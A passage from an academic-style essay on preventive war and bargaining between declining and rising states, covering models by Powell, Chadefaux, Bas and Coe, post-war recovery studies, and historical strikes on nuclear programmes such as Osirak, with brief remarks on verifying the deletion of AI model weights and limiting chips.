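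The two findings are compatible, since a resentful country may keep the peace for years while it is too weak to fight. But when a country's rise is based on knowledge, the quality of the relationship matters more than how long the peace has lasted. A peace that rests on weakness is at risk once the country recovers, and the skills it retains speed up that recovery.

### Giving up power instead of fighting over it

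All these solutions come after a war has started. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't prevent the war by making itself less powerful. In the usual model, states bargain only over the prize. Chadefaux lets them also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war. The rising state can then hand over some of those resources today, which lowers what it could demand tomorrow. Its promise of restraint becomes believable because it will lack the strength to break it. If both sides are fully informed, war never occurs in this model, however large or rapid the expected shift.

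States do make such bargains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose shipbuilding programme worried Britain, accepted limits on its navy. The treaty required destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, went further by placing two industries essential to war under a shared authority. The authority could fine members but not physically stop them. Chadefaux argues that its monitoring would still give early warning of violations, and that the arrangement, unlike the Versailles treaty, did not hold back Germany's economic growth.

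Knowledge is harder to bargain away than material resources. Chadefaux lists it with resolve, morale and experience as capabilities that are "typically impossible to give up or transfer". He thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because knowledge helps win wars mainly when combined with material resources, which a state can give up. Luxembourg, for example, has advanced technology but could never rival Russia militarily.

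He illustrates this with a formula in which power equals MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material capabilities, I is immaterial ones such as knowledge, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the material part. If a is 0.5 and R's knowledge doubles, R can keep its power constant by halving its material capabilities. If a is 0.2, it has to cut them to a sixteenth. R can therefore offset its gain in knowledge in theory whenever a is above zero, but the cuts become ruinous when power depends mostly on knowledge.

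Other limits in Chadefaux's argument apply strongly to AI. The chips that a state would give up also earn money and support research, so giving them up would reduce its prosperity as well as its military strength. It would also weaken the state against all its rivals, not only the one it wants to reassure. A government that accepts these losses may face violent opposition at home. In 1930 Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason, and an assassin tried to kill him later that year. A new government may also abandon the deal.

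Chadefaux's model leaves out verification because it assumes both sides already know everything relevant. In practice, D would have to check what R had given up. D could watch a shipyard break up a battleship and be sure the ship was gone. If R deleted an AI model's weights in front of inspectors, they would know only that one copy was gone. They could prove R had cheated if they found a hidden copy, but an unsuccessful search would prove very little. Deletion also wouldn't remove what R's researchers had learned from training the model.

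R could instead reduce its lead by giving D the same model. D could run it to confirm that it worked, and R would not have to weaken itself against other countries. But D still couldn't tell whether R had kept a better model. An agreement to limit chips and data centres would be easier to check, at least for large sites, and would restrict what R could do with any weights it had hidden. Unlike the scrapping of a battleship, though, the limits would need checking for as long as the knowledge remained useful, because R could resume work whenever it regained the equipment.

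## What an attack is worth when it only delays the rival

If an attack destroys a rising state's laboratories but leaves its engineers and files, it will probably only delay the shift in power. The declining state (D) will still face that shift some years later. Whether the delay justifies an attack depends on how much D would otherwise lose in each of those years and how much it would lose by attacking. The calculation below illustrates this using Powell's setup, modified so that an attack only delays the shift. The calculation does not come from Powell's article.

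### Putting a value on delay

Suppose the large shift in the standard model's example will make the rising state (R) stronger next year unless D attacks now. D can keep 0.73 of the yearly prize until the shift and 0.46 afterwards. The difference of 0.27 a year is the stake, g, which equals Δ(1 − d) in the model's terms.

An attack costs D a one-off amount, c, and postpones the shift by T years. D therefore avoids losing g in each of the next T years. Before subtracting the cost, the attack is worth

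V(T) = g(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) = gδ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

A permanent halt would be worth gδ/(1 − δ), so a delay of T years is worth a fraction 1 − δᵀ of that. The table uses the earlier discount factor of 0.95 and gives values as multiples of one year's whole prize.

| Length of delay | Value to D | Share of a permanent halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 0.13 | 2.5% |
| One year | 0.26 | 5% |
| Two years | 0.50 | 10% |
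| Five years | 1.16 | 23% |
| Ten years | 2.06 | 40% |
| Permanent | 5.13 | 100% |

If δ is 0.95, a delay has to last about thirteen and a half years to be worth half as much as a permanent halt, and if δ is 0.99, it has to last 69 years. With δ at 0.95, applying the standard model to an attack that delays the rival by two years would overstate D's gain about tenfold.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) has the closest published formula to this one. In its model, the target has no opportunity to arm for N periods after a preventive war. The condition for the war to be worthwhile has the same form as V(T) > c, with T equal to N + 1. The extra period is the time the target needs to arm once it has the opportunity again.

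### A rise that nothing can stop

If R would reach its new strength on the same date whatever D did, T is zero and so is V(T). D would suffer the losses of an attack and face the same rival next year. The size of the threat makes no difference, because any stake multiplied by a delay of zero is zero. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue more generally that there is no point in accepting the losses and risks of fighting if the commitment problem will still exist afterwards. D can therefore be right to fear decline and still have no preventive reason to fight.

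D might instead use its last year of superiority to seize something valuable, such as a province. Once R is stronger, though, it can demand the province back, or something of equal value, because it can expect 0.54 of the yearly prize by going to war, whoever holds the province. D therefore gains at most the 0.27 that R holds now, for a single year, and R could hand that over without a fight.

D benefits from a seizure for longer if R can't take back what D gained. D might mine and sell a province's ore before the shift, or take ground that makes D harder to defeat. Suppose holding a mountain pass permanently lowers R's chance of winning by five percentage points, so that it rises to 0.55 instead of 0.6. D would then keep an extra 0.045 of the prize each year from next year on, worth about 0.86 in total. That is more than D would gain from a three-year delay. But the pass would be worth just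 as much if R were not rising. R's rise affects only when D should attack, because D has a better chance of taking the pass now than it will have later.

The two states can often bargain even over ground like this. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which each concession of territory changes the odds in the next war. If small concessions change the odds only slightly, the states never fight. They may fight over a ridge or river that changes the odds abruptly. But Powell finds that when war does lasting damage, fighting is certain only if the jump in the odds is at least d/(1 − d), about 0.11 in the running example. The pass changes the odds by 0.05, well below that threshold.

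Leaders may also have domestic reasons to attack. Powell models a government that expects a victorious war to help it stay in power. Suppose the faction out of power gets a fifth of whatever the country has, and victory would raise the government's chance of staying in office from 50 to 80 per cent. If D has a 70 per cent chance of winning and war destroys a tenth of the prize, D's government would reject any settlement that gave the country less than about 0.86 of the prize. R would fight rather than let D have more than 0.73, so they go to war even though the balance of power between them isn't about to shift. If D attacks a programme it knows it can't slow down, it probably has a domestic reason of this kind.

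### What the rival can pay at once

R can also offer D something in return for not attacking. This year R holds p(1 − d), or 0.27 of the prize, and can give D all of it. (The figure matches the stake only because p and Δ are both 0.3 in this example.) R has good reason to pay. It will be strong enough next year to demand a larger share, and an attack would both postpone that and wreck its facilities. D therefore attacks only if

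V(T) > c + p(1 − d)

Even an attack that cost D nothing would have to delay R by slightly more than a year to be worthwhile, because R can match the value of any shorter delay with a single year's concession. The minimum delay rises steeply with the cost of the attack. It is 3.2 years if the attack costs D half of one year's prize, 5.5 years if it costs one year's prize, and 11.4 years if it costs twice that. If the attack costs more than 4.86 times one year's prize, it is not worthwhile even if it stops R permanently.

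These figures apply only if R knows that it is in danger and knows what D would accept. If R thinks D is bluffing, it may offer nothing, and D may then launch an attack that both sides would have given something up to avoid.

R's earlier concessions don't count towards the total, because D could accept them for nine years and attack in the tenth. R therefore has to make peace attractive in the last year before the shift, and it can give only what it holds then.

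The figure of 4.86 is the same one that Powell's general condition gives for the growth in what R can secure by force. Powell's condition compares that growth with the 2 that war would destroy, so it is the special case of this test in which an attack costs D 2 and stops R for good. The effect of weakening D's attack is easier to see if one rearranges the condition as

M_D(t) + δM_R(t+1) > B

The left side adds what D can secure by force today to the discounted value of what R can secure tomorrow. War follows if the total exceeds B, the value of holding the whole prize forever, because no division can then satisfy both sides. In the standard model, D can secure 12.6 and the discounted value of what R can secure is 10.26. The total is 22.86, which exceeds the B of 20.

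If D bears the same cost of 2 but gains only a ten-year delay, its payoff from attacking falls to 9.53. The two claims then add up to 19.79, which leaves room for a deal. R still rises as far and as fast as before, but peace is possible because D has less to gain from force and has to accept terms it would have rejected before. D gets at most 9.74 from this peace, compared with the 12.6 it could expect from a war that settled everything.

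This calculation holds R's claim at 0.54 a year. If R's own wars would also be indecisive, R could demand more or less than that, and every value in the first table would change in proportion to the stake.

The calculation also assumes that a delaying attack is D's best military option. If D could conquer R outright, it could still expect 12.6 from doing so, and the poor returns from bombing laboratories would not prevent war. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, leave limited attacks out of their model for simplicity. They reason that the choice between a limited attack and a decisive war would depend only on which was more cost-effective, and that fighting would occur for the same reasons either way. But the omission matters when D has no realistic prospect of conquest, as against a nuclear-armed rival, because whether D fights at all may then depend on how long an attack would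 delay R.

Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, uses "hassling" to mean limited force that slows a rival's rise and leaves the two sides able to bargain. Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor is one example. Hassling can prevent a larger war because it reduces the coming shift with smaller losses than that war would bring. *Hassling as Money Burning*, a theoretical note on minor conflicts, describes another way it can keep the peace. If low-level fighting would continue even after a major war, the winner would gain less. That lowers M_D(t), so D has less reason to start the major war.

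### Why patience can favour peace

In the standard model, patience makes D more willing to attack, because the benefits of victory last forever. If an attack only delays the rival, the effect of patience depends on how long the damage lasts.

Suppose first that D bears a one-off cost. As δ approaches 1, the value of a delay rises towards gT, which is 2.7 for ten years. After R's best offer, a very patient D would accept a cost of at most 2.43 for that delay. For a permanent halt, D would accept any one-off cost if it were patient enough. Debs and Monteiro find the same kind of limit. In their model, a preventive war keeps the target from arming for N periods, and even very patient states don't find it worthwhile if the shift in power is less than 1/(N + 1) of the war's cost. If N is four, the shift must be more than a fifth of that cost.

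Powell, however, prefers to treat the damage from war as permanent. After an attack, D might lose some of its trade for good, or have to spend more on defence every year. The next table gives the largest permanent yearly loss that D would accept after R had offered everything it could.

| Discount factor (δ) | For a permanent halt | For a ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
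| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Patience makes D willing to bear more damage in the middle column but less in the last, where the acceptable loss shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. A very patient D cares mostly about the distant future, when R has completed its rise anyway and D still bears the damage from the attack.

The reversal is only partial, because a very impatient D doesn't attack either. When δ is 0.5, R's immediate concession prevents even an attack that would cause no damage. D would accept the most damage for a ten-year delay when δ is about 0.84.

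The reversal holds only if the damage to D outlasts the delay. If D recovers from the attack within a few years, it is again weighing a finite loss against gT, and a patient D may well attack. R's patience matters too. In Debs and Monteiro's model, D can offer R concessions in return for not arming. A more patient R demands larger concessions because it puts more value on the strength it would be giving up.

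### The two effects of copying speed

The length of the delay depends on what R has to replace. Let N be the time R would need to build the capability from scratch, and e the erasable share, which is the part of that time that rests on things an attack can destroy. If D attacks when the programme is nearly complete, the delay is

T = eN

Suppose one programme takes ten years to build, and half of that time goes into plant and materials that D can destroy. An attack delays it by five years, which is worth 1.16 to D. A second programme takes only one year, because R can copy most of what it needs, and only a fifth of that time goes into things D can destroy. An attack delays it by about ten weeks, which is worth 0.05. These numbers are chosen for contrast and are not estimates of any real programme. D might attack the first programme if the cost were below 0.89. It would have no reason to attack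 the second, because R could easily offer D more than 0.05.

Fast copying also brings the loss closer, so D discounts it less and is more eager to attack. If an attack in the final year could stop a programme for good, its value to D at the start of the programme would be 3.23 for a ten-year programme, when the attack is nine years away, and 5.13 for a one-year programme, almost 60 per cent more. When an attack only delays R, its value at the start falls from 0.73 for the slow programme to 0.05 for the fast one, because in this example the shorter delay matters far more than the nearer loss.

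Models in which war ends the programme include only the nearer loss. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, R has some chance of acquiring the technology in each period, and a higher chance makes war more likely. Espionage can raise that chance, because a spy can steal what another state has already invented. Until R succeeds, it can offer at most the whole prize in each period, and faster copying also shortens the time during which it can keep making offers.

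In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe give a condition for war that extends Powell's test to a rise with no fixed date. If λ is R's chance of success in each period, D attacks when

M_D + [δλ/(1 − δ(1 − λ))]M_R > B

Here M_R is what R could secure by force once it has the weapon. If R is certain to get the weapon next period, λ is 1 and the expression in square brackets equals δ, as in Powell's condition. With the figures for the standard model, D fights only if R's chance of getting the weapon is above roughly 11.5 per cent a year. In this version, a higher chance can only make war more likely, because D's attack always stops R permanently.

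Both of Bas and Coe's models also explain why D might wait. If R becomes more likely to succeed as its programme advances, D prefers to put off the costs of war until success seems close. The formula T = eN suggests another reason to wait, because a young programme has built little that D could destroy. But D may wait too long. In a private note in June 1946, President Truman mentioned using atomic bombs to "drop one on Stalin", yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, which tested a bomb three years later. Bas and Coe attribute his inaction partly to the Americans mistakenly believing that the Soviets would need much longer. Other accounts put more weight on moral doubts and on how unprepared the United States was for war.

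R can make that kind of mistake more likely by hiding its progress, even if everyone knows the programme exists. In the 2016 model, the programme has two stages, and the longer D goes without news, the more convinced it becomes that R has reached the second. D may therefore attack only because it has heard nothing. If a programme takes only a year, D has little time to wait or investigate.

Fast copying reduces the value of delaying a rival but not of eliminating it, so D may also try something more drastic when limited attacks achieve little. Bas and Coe apply their 2012 model to the Musket Wars, a series of unusually intense conflicts among Maori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. European ships brought muskets to trade, and no tribe could predict where they would land or stop its rivals from buying. Tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that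 had none, which Bas and Coe interpret as preventive war. Seizing a rival's muskets would probably have gained little time, since the next ship could replace them.

In Schram's model, R chooses how much to invest without knowing exactly how well D can carry out limited strikes. If D becomes visibly better at them, R may invest more, because it now expects a raid rather than a full war. Schram applies this to Iraq. In 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Iraq had turned away inspectors. Saddam Hussein may have concluded that further defiance would bring more of the same, and so taken risks that ended in the invasion of 2003. The model shows that this explanation is coherent, but we can't tell from it what Saddam believed.

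Debs and Monteiro find a related effect when D cannot always see whether its target is arming. War becomes possible under a wider range of conditions if it delays the target for longer. But where war was already possible, a longer delay makes it less likely, because the target has more to lose from being caught and tries to arm less often. An attack that causes only a short delay may therefore fail to discourage the programme that provokes it. When the delay is longer, a larger share of the wars that do occur are mistakes by D, because more of its targets were not arming.

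### What the delay formula assumes

The formula treats the delay as known in advance, though D would probably have only a rough guess. It also assumes that R resumes its work with the same aims and plan. An angry R might spend more on rebuilding, which would shorten T, or might demand more once it was strong, which would raise g. The formula leaves out repeated strikes and any contests that D might win for good during the delay.

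It also assumes that R's advantage never fades. Suppose instead that the advantage would last five years whenever it began, perhaps because D would catch up. A five-year delay would then postpone a five-year loss without shortening it. The delay's value would fall from 1.16 to 0.26, and R could prevent the attack by making a concession this year.

The assumption with the largest effect is that D cannot reverse the shift once it is complete, which gives D a deadline. Suppose D gives up one year's prize to attack and holds R back for ten years, for a net gain of 1.06. If D can act only before R finishes, it loses the whole 1.06 by missing the chance. If D could suspend R's advantage just as well by attacking afterwards, it would lose only 5 per cent of that gain, or about 0.05, by waiting a year. D could use the year to see whether R had succeeded and whether it was exploiting its new strength.

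The assumption is reasonable for nuclear weapons, because a state that has them can threaten to retaliate. It is weaker when R's advantage depends on large, visible machinery, which D could still attack after R had pulled ahead. By then R might be using its new strength to defend the machinery, so D would probably lose more in a later attack.

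## What survived the destruction of cities and laboratories

The value of a delaying attack depends heavily on the erasable share, which is hard to observe in a secret weapons programme. The evidence is better on how countries, cities and university departments recovered after losing much of their buildings and equipment and, in a few cases, many of their people.

### Defeated countries

In 1977 the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler asked whether losing a major war weakens a country for good. They extended each country's growth trend from before the world wars and compared it with what the country actually produced. The losers fell far below their trends but then grew unusually fast, and within 15 to 20 years they had roughly caught up with them. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor and gave it a chapter in their book *The War Ledger* (1980). They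 concluded that the distribution of power soon returns to about what it would have been without the war.

This contradicts the lock-in assumption, but the victory still has value. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, a delay of 15 years is worth 54 per cent of a permanent halt, and a delay of 20 years is worth 64 per cent. The real figures would be lower because the loser closes the gap gradually.

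Researchers who project pre-war trends must choose, somewhat arbitrarily, how many years of growth to project from, as Chupilkin and Kóczán (2022) point out in *The economic consequences of war*. If growth averaged 2 per cent a year over one period and 3 per cent over another, the two projections differ by about a third after 30 years, so the same country could seem to have recovered by one projection but not by the other.

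The standard explanation for fast recovery is that when a country loses capital (buildings, machines and infrastructure) but keeps its workers and know-how, investors have a strong reason to rebuild. If output rises with the cube root of capital, a common textbook assumption, a country that loses 30 per cent of its capital loses only 11 per cent of its output, while the return on each new machine rises by 27 per cent. Chupilkin and Kóczán cite figures showing that Germany, France and Italy came out of the Second World War with between a fifth and two-fifths less capital than they had in 1939. Even with this incentive to rebuild, the three countries took 20 to 25 years to return to their pre-war trend in capital.

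Another explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson, is that defeat sweeps away entrenched interest groups and so makes an economy more competitive. Kugler and Marina Arbetman tested this in *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective* (1989). Developed countries that suffered more economic destruction recovered faster, but the destruction of their political structures did not help explain the remaining differences in recovery speed. The first result is partly arithmetic, since a country that has lost more has more to regain.

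The phoenix factor also seems to occur mainly in rich countries. Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues (2013), in *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, examined the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the belligerents recovered their population losses, but only the most developed fully recovered economically within a generation. Less developed countries regained part of their earlier economic performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty.

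Newer studies include many more wars and use different comparisons. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, measure output against each country's pre-war trend. Chupilkin and Kóczán compare each country with a weighted mix of peaceful countries that resembled it before the war. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, also compare against countries at peace, and they track economies separately after the fighting stops. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, report the most pessimistic findings of the four studies.

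| Study | Wars covered | Loss where the war was fought | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federle and colleagues | Wars since 1870, with economic data for 60 countries | Nearly 10% of output four years after the war began | About half by year eight, complete by about year 12 |
| Chupilkin and Kóczán | Almost 400 wars since 1816 | Over 7 percentage points of output per person a year after the war ended | Productivity within about five years of peace; population and capital still lower |
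| Balima and colleagues | 170 conflict onsets and 158 endings, 1946–2024 | About 7% of output within five years of onset | About half after five years of lasting peace |
| *The Economic Consequences of War* | 115 conflicts over 75 years | 13% of output | None after a decade |

Civil wars account for some of the disagreement. They are common in these samples, and Benmelech and Monteiro find that they do more economic damage than wars between states. None of the four studies isolates preventive wars. Chupilkin and Kóczán do not count a country as a war site if the enemy attacked only its military infrastructure, so their estimates cover wars much more destructive than a raid on a few laboratories.

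Federle and colleagues' results suggest that destroyed factories and equipment cause only a small part of the lost output. In their estimates, the capital stock falls by a little over 4 per cent in eight years. On the cube-root assumption, that would reduce output by about 1.4 per cent, far less than the fall of nearly 10 per cent they find. Much of the rest shows up as lower productivity, meaning that the country gets less out of its remaining workers and machines. Productivity also falls when trains stop running and suppliers close, so the drop probably doesn't mean that people have forgotten how to do their jobs.

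It is less clear how quickly productivity returns. Chupilkin and Kóczán find a five-year recovery, but they base this on at most 57 cases, all since 1950, which excludes the original phoenix cases. Balima and colleagues find that productivity and capital do not catch up noticeably in the first five years of peace, and that most of the recovery comes from people returning to work.

Relative power also depends on what happens to the attacker. Federle and colleagues find that countries fighting on someone else's soil lose no output on average. A war on the rival's territory can therefore shift relative economic strength for about a decade, even if the rival eventually recovers.

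Germany and Japan are also unusual because the victors helped them recover. Kugler and colleagues think foreign aid made little difference to the most developed countries, but the victors affected recovery in other ways, such as by deciding where millions of refugees could live. Ciccone and Nimczik (2024) compared places on either side of the border between the American zone of Germany, which admitted refugees, and the French zone, which largely kept them out. The two sides were economically similar before 1945, but productivity and wages later became higher where refugees could settle. Part of West Germany's recovery therefore came from people who had not lived there before the war. A victor that wanted to keep its rival weak would be unlikely to repeat these policies, so the post-war record may exaggerate how fast such a rival would recover.

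### Bombed cities

Cities within one country share a government, occupation and national aid, so comparing them avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein studied the American bombing of Japan, which destroyed about half the buildings in 66 cities. They tested whether the cities that shrank most during the war grew most afterwards, and found that most cities regained their prewar size ranking within about 15 years.

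Davis and Weinstein concluded that lasting features of a location, such as a good harbour, determine which places become large, while the benefits firms get from being near each other affect how large those places become. Two theories of city growth had suggested that bombed cities might not recover. If cities grow through a series of random shocks, a bombed city should stay smaller than it would have been. If they grow because firms benefit from being close together, a large enough shock could push a city into permanent decline.

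A follow-up paper, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, found that the bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before. We would expect this if workers and business owners kept their skills, but the same advantages of location could also have attracted the industries back.

*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* used block-level records from Hiroshima and found that the destroyed centre was again the main hub of economic activity within five years. The centre's measurable geographic advantages do not explain its recovery. People may have rebuilt there partly because they expected others to do so. Recovery was less complete across Tokyo's neighbourhoods, where those that suffered more in the firebombing were still slightly worse off decades later, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*.

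These studies measure recovery relative to other Japanese cities, so they cannot show whether Japan recovered relative to the United States. Bombed cities could also draw builders, goods and returning residents from places that had escaped bombing, whereas a weapons programme with a single laboratory has no others to draw on.

### Scientists and buildings

German and Austrian universities provide closer evidence on research, because they lost scientists and buildings in separate events. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Between 1940 and 1945, Allied bombing damaged many university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these losses to measure how much each reduced scientific output.

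It is normally hard to tell whether a department publishes a lot because of its scientists or its facilities, since good departments attract both talented people and money for facilities. The dismissals depended on ancestry and politics, and the bombs that hit universities were mostly part of inaccurate raids on whole cities. Neither loss fell mainly on departments that were already declining. Waldinger could therefore compare physics, chemistry and mathematics departments that had lost many scientists, or much of their buildings, with those that had lost little or nothing. He followed them at seven dates between 1926 and 1980.

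Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the 0.05 reduction from losing 10 per cent of its physical capital. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a median department to about the 42nd percentile, and the loss of physical capital would move it to about the 48th.

Departments that had lost scientists also took longer to recover. They were still producing less in 1980, almost 50 years after the first dismissals, while bombed departments had caught up by 1961. Waldinger estimates that the dismissals did about nine times as much harm to German science overall as the bombing. Losing leading scientists was especially damaging because they had attracted other good researchers. Without them, a department found it harder to hire well, so the loss carried over into the next generation.

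This suggests that buildings are a poor target for an attacker who wants to do permanent harm to research, but bombing them could still cause a useful delay. Waldinger's first postwar measurement was in 1950, five years after the last raids, and the bombed departments were still behind. Even after a department returns to its old rate of work, it may not have made up the work it missed. If it worked at half speed for four years and then at its normal speed, it would remain two years behind. Organski and Kugler describe a stronger kind of recovery, in which the losers grew faster than before until they had closed the gap.

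The results do not apply directly to weapons programmes. Mathematicians need little equipment, and much of the physics and chemistry of the period needed less than a modern enrichment plant does. Physical losses would probably matter more in a programme that relied on such a plant. The Nazi government also removed scientists across a whole country by law, which a foreign attacker could not do. The dismissed scientists kept their knowledge, and Germany's enemies benefited from it because many of them continued their careers in Britain and the United States.

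More recent evidence suggests that some equipment is much harder to replace than the wartime results imply. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes research on laboratories struck by fires, floods and explosions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a large and lasting fall in output, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly. This makes sense because a team can reorder a standard microscope, but an instrument or sample collection built up over years contains some of the team's past work, which a bomb can destroy even if everyone who did it survives.

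### Skills that need practice

Waldinger's departments could lose skill when people left, but weapons programmes can also lose it when people stay and stop doing the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi base their argument about uninventing nuclear weapons on the historical record and designers' recollections. They expect that a state resuming the work after such a loss would be partly reinventing the bomb.

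Physicists underestimated this skill from the beginning. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would not be challenging enough. The laboratory grew to employ thousands of people, and they spent much of their effort on engineering problems that proved harder than the physicists had expected.

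However, Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a 1960s experiment in which Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified information. They produced a credible design but did not have to build it. The skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise include making the parts and judging whether the finished weapon will work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a state could recover a basic design after losing its experts, but weak evidence that it could quickly recover a working programme.

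Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines biological weapons programmes that struggled without being bombed. She compares state programmes, including the Soviet and Iraqi ones, with the efforts of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that failed to make effective weapons. Money, documents and laboratory equipment were often not enough. Success depended on specialists working together for long periods, and on managers who let them share what they learned. Secrecy made both harder by keeping teams apart. Her cases suggest that an attack might slow a programme by scattering its staff, even if it killed none of them. They do not show how long the delay would last, because the programmes failed for several reasons.

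These forms of loss usually take years. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, who writes that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". After a raid, a state's designers can avoid such an absence by continuing to work on paper or on small experiments. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, institutions and political meaning. A government could dismantle its own programme in this way, and an occupier might be able to force it to, but bombing could not bring about all of these changes.

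### From recovery to the erasable share

These studies measure output and population rather than the time needed to rebuild a particular capability, so none of them gives a figure for the erasable share. They do suggest that how long a plant took to build is often a poor guide to the delay caused by destroying it.

American shipbuilding illustrates how much practice can save. Chupilkin and Kóczán cite a finding that the labour needed to build a Liberty ship, a standard wartime cargo vessel, fell by 55 per cent between 1941 and 1944. If a rival had spent five years of a ten-year programme building a plant, and experience let it rebuild in 45 per cent of that time, the delay would be about two and a quarter years instead of five. The erasable share would fall from 0.5 to 0.225. Rebuilding a single plant would probably save less, because American shipyards built thousands of similar ships, and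 experience does little to shorten the wait for concrete to set or for a foreign supplier to deliver.

Custom equipment and lost staff would raise the share again. If the same rival needed another year to replace instruments its scientists had made themselves, and another six months to train replacements for staff who had left, the delay would be three and three-quarter years. The rival can limit staff losses by continuing to pay its team while the plant is in ruins.

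## What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical test of what force can do to a technology when the knowledge behind it survives. The basic physics of the bomb has been public since 1945, so a state that wants one mainly lacks fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. It can enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. Or it can make plutonium by running a reactor and then chemically extracting the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Both routes need large plants that aircraft can destroy if the attacker knows where they are.

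### Sixteen attacks from 1942 to 2007

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They counted only cases in which a state used force against facilities linked to a weapons programme in order to delay the bomb. The earliest were Allied operations against a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor research. Later cases include Iranian and Iraqi attacks on each other's reactors in the 1980s and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Only two attacks came in peacetime, when Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

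Kreps and Fuhrmann judged an attack by whether the target then needed longer to build a bomb. They also considered indirect effects, such as a foreign supplier ending its help. The peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. The wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In 1991 American planners started with two nuclear sites on their target list, and UN inspectors later uncovered more than 20.

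The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb. This fits poorly with the formula T = eN, which seemed to imply that an attacker should wait. A young programme tends to keep its equipment in one place, depend on foreign suppliers and employ few people who could rebuild it. If the attacker waits, the rival has more to lose but also more time to learn and disperse, and in these cases the extra time seems to have mattered more.

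Two peacetime cases can't support a general rule. Governments also choose their targets, and Kreps and Fuhrmann collected cases in which leaders seriously considered an attack but decided against it. If leaders tend to attack where they expect success, the record will overstate what a typical strike would achieve.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack fairly unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some possibly secret, and had the skilled people to rebuild "in relatively short order". Israel and the United States bombed Iran 13 years later, which tested the second prediction as well as the first.

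### Osirak and the programme that followed

Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Supporters of the raid credit it with preventing Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 war with Iraq, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and found that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had mixed effects. Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons programme before the raid, and the raid prompted it to start one. But losing the reactor also pushed Iraq towards uranium enrichment, a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

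Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, had reached a similar view in 2005. He argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to do so. On this account, Israel destroyed a closely monitored reactor that was unlikely to give Iraq a bomb, and Iraq replaced it with a larger effort outside international monitoring.

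Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid on Iraq's reactor and later headed Israeli military intelligence, wrote that after Israel's attacks the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best, given what Iraq did in the 1980s. Yadlin's claim is literally true of the reactor. France first offered to rebuild it, but a later agreement with Iraq did not provide for that, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count the loss of French help among the raid's benefits. The best argument for the raid is that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

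Whether the raid deserves the credit for that depends on how likely Iraq was to seek a bomb without it. In the terms of the delay model, suppose Iraq would have started a weapons programme with probability q if Israel had left the reactor alone. The raid made the programme certain but put off its completion by T years. Even if the raid itself cost nothing, Israel gained only if

q > δᵀ

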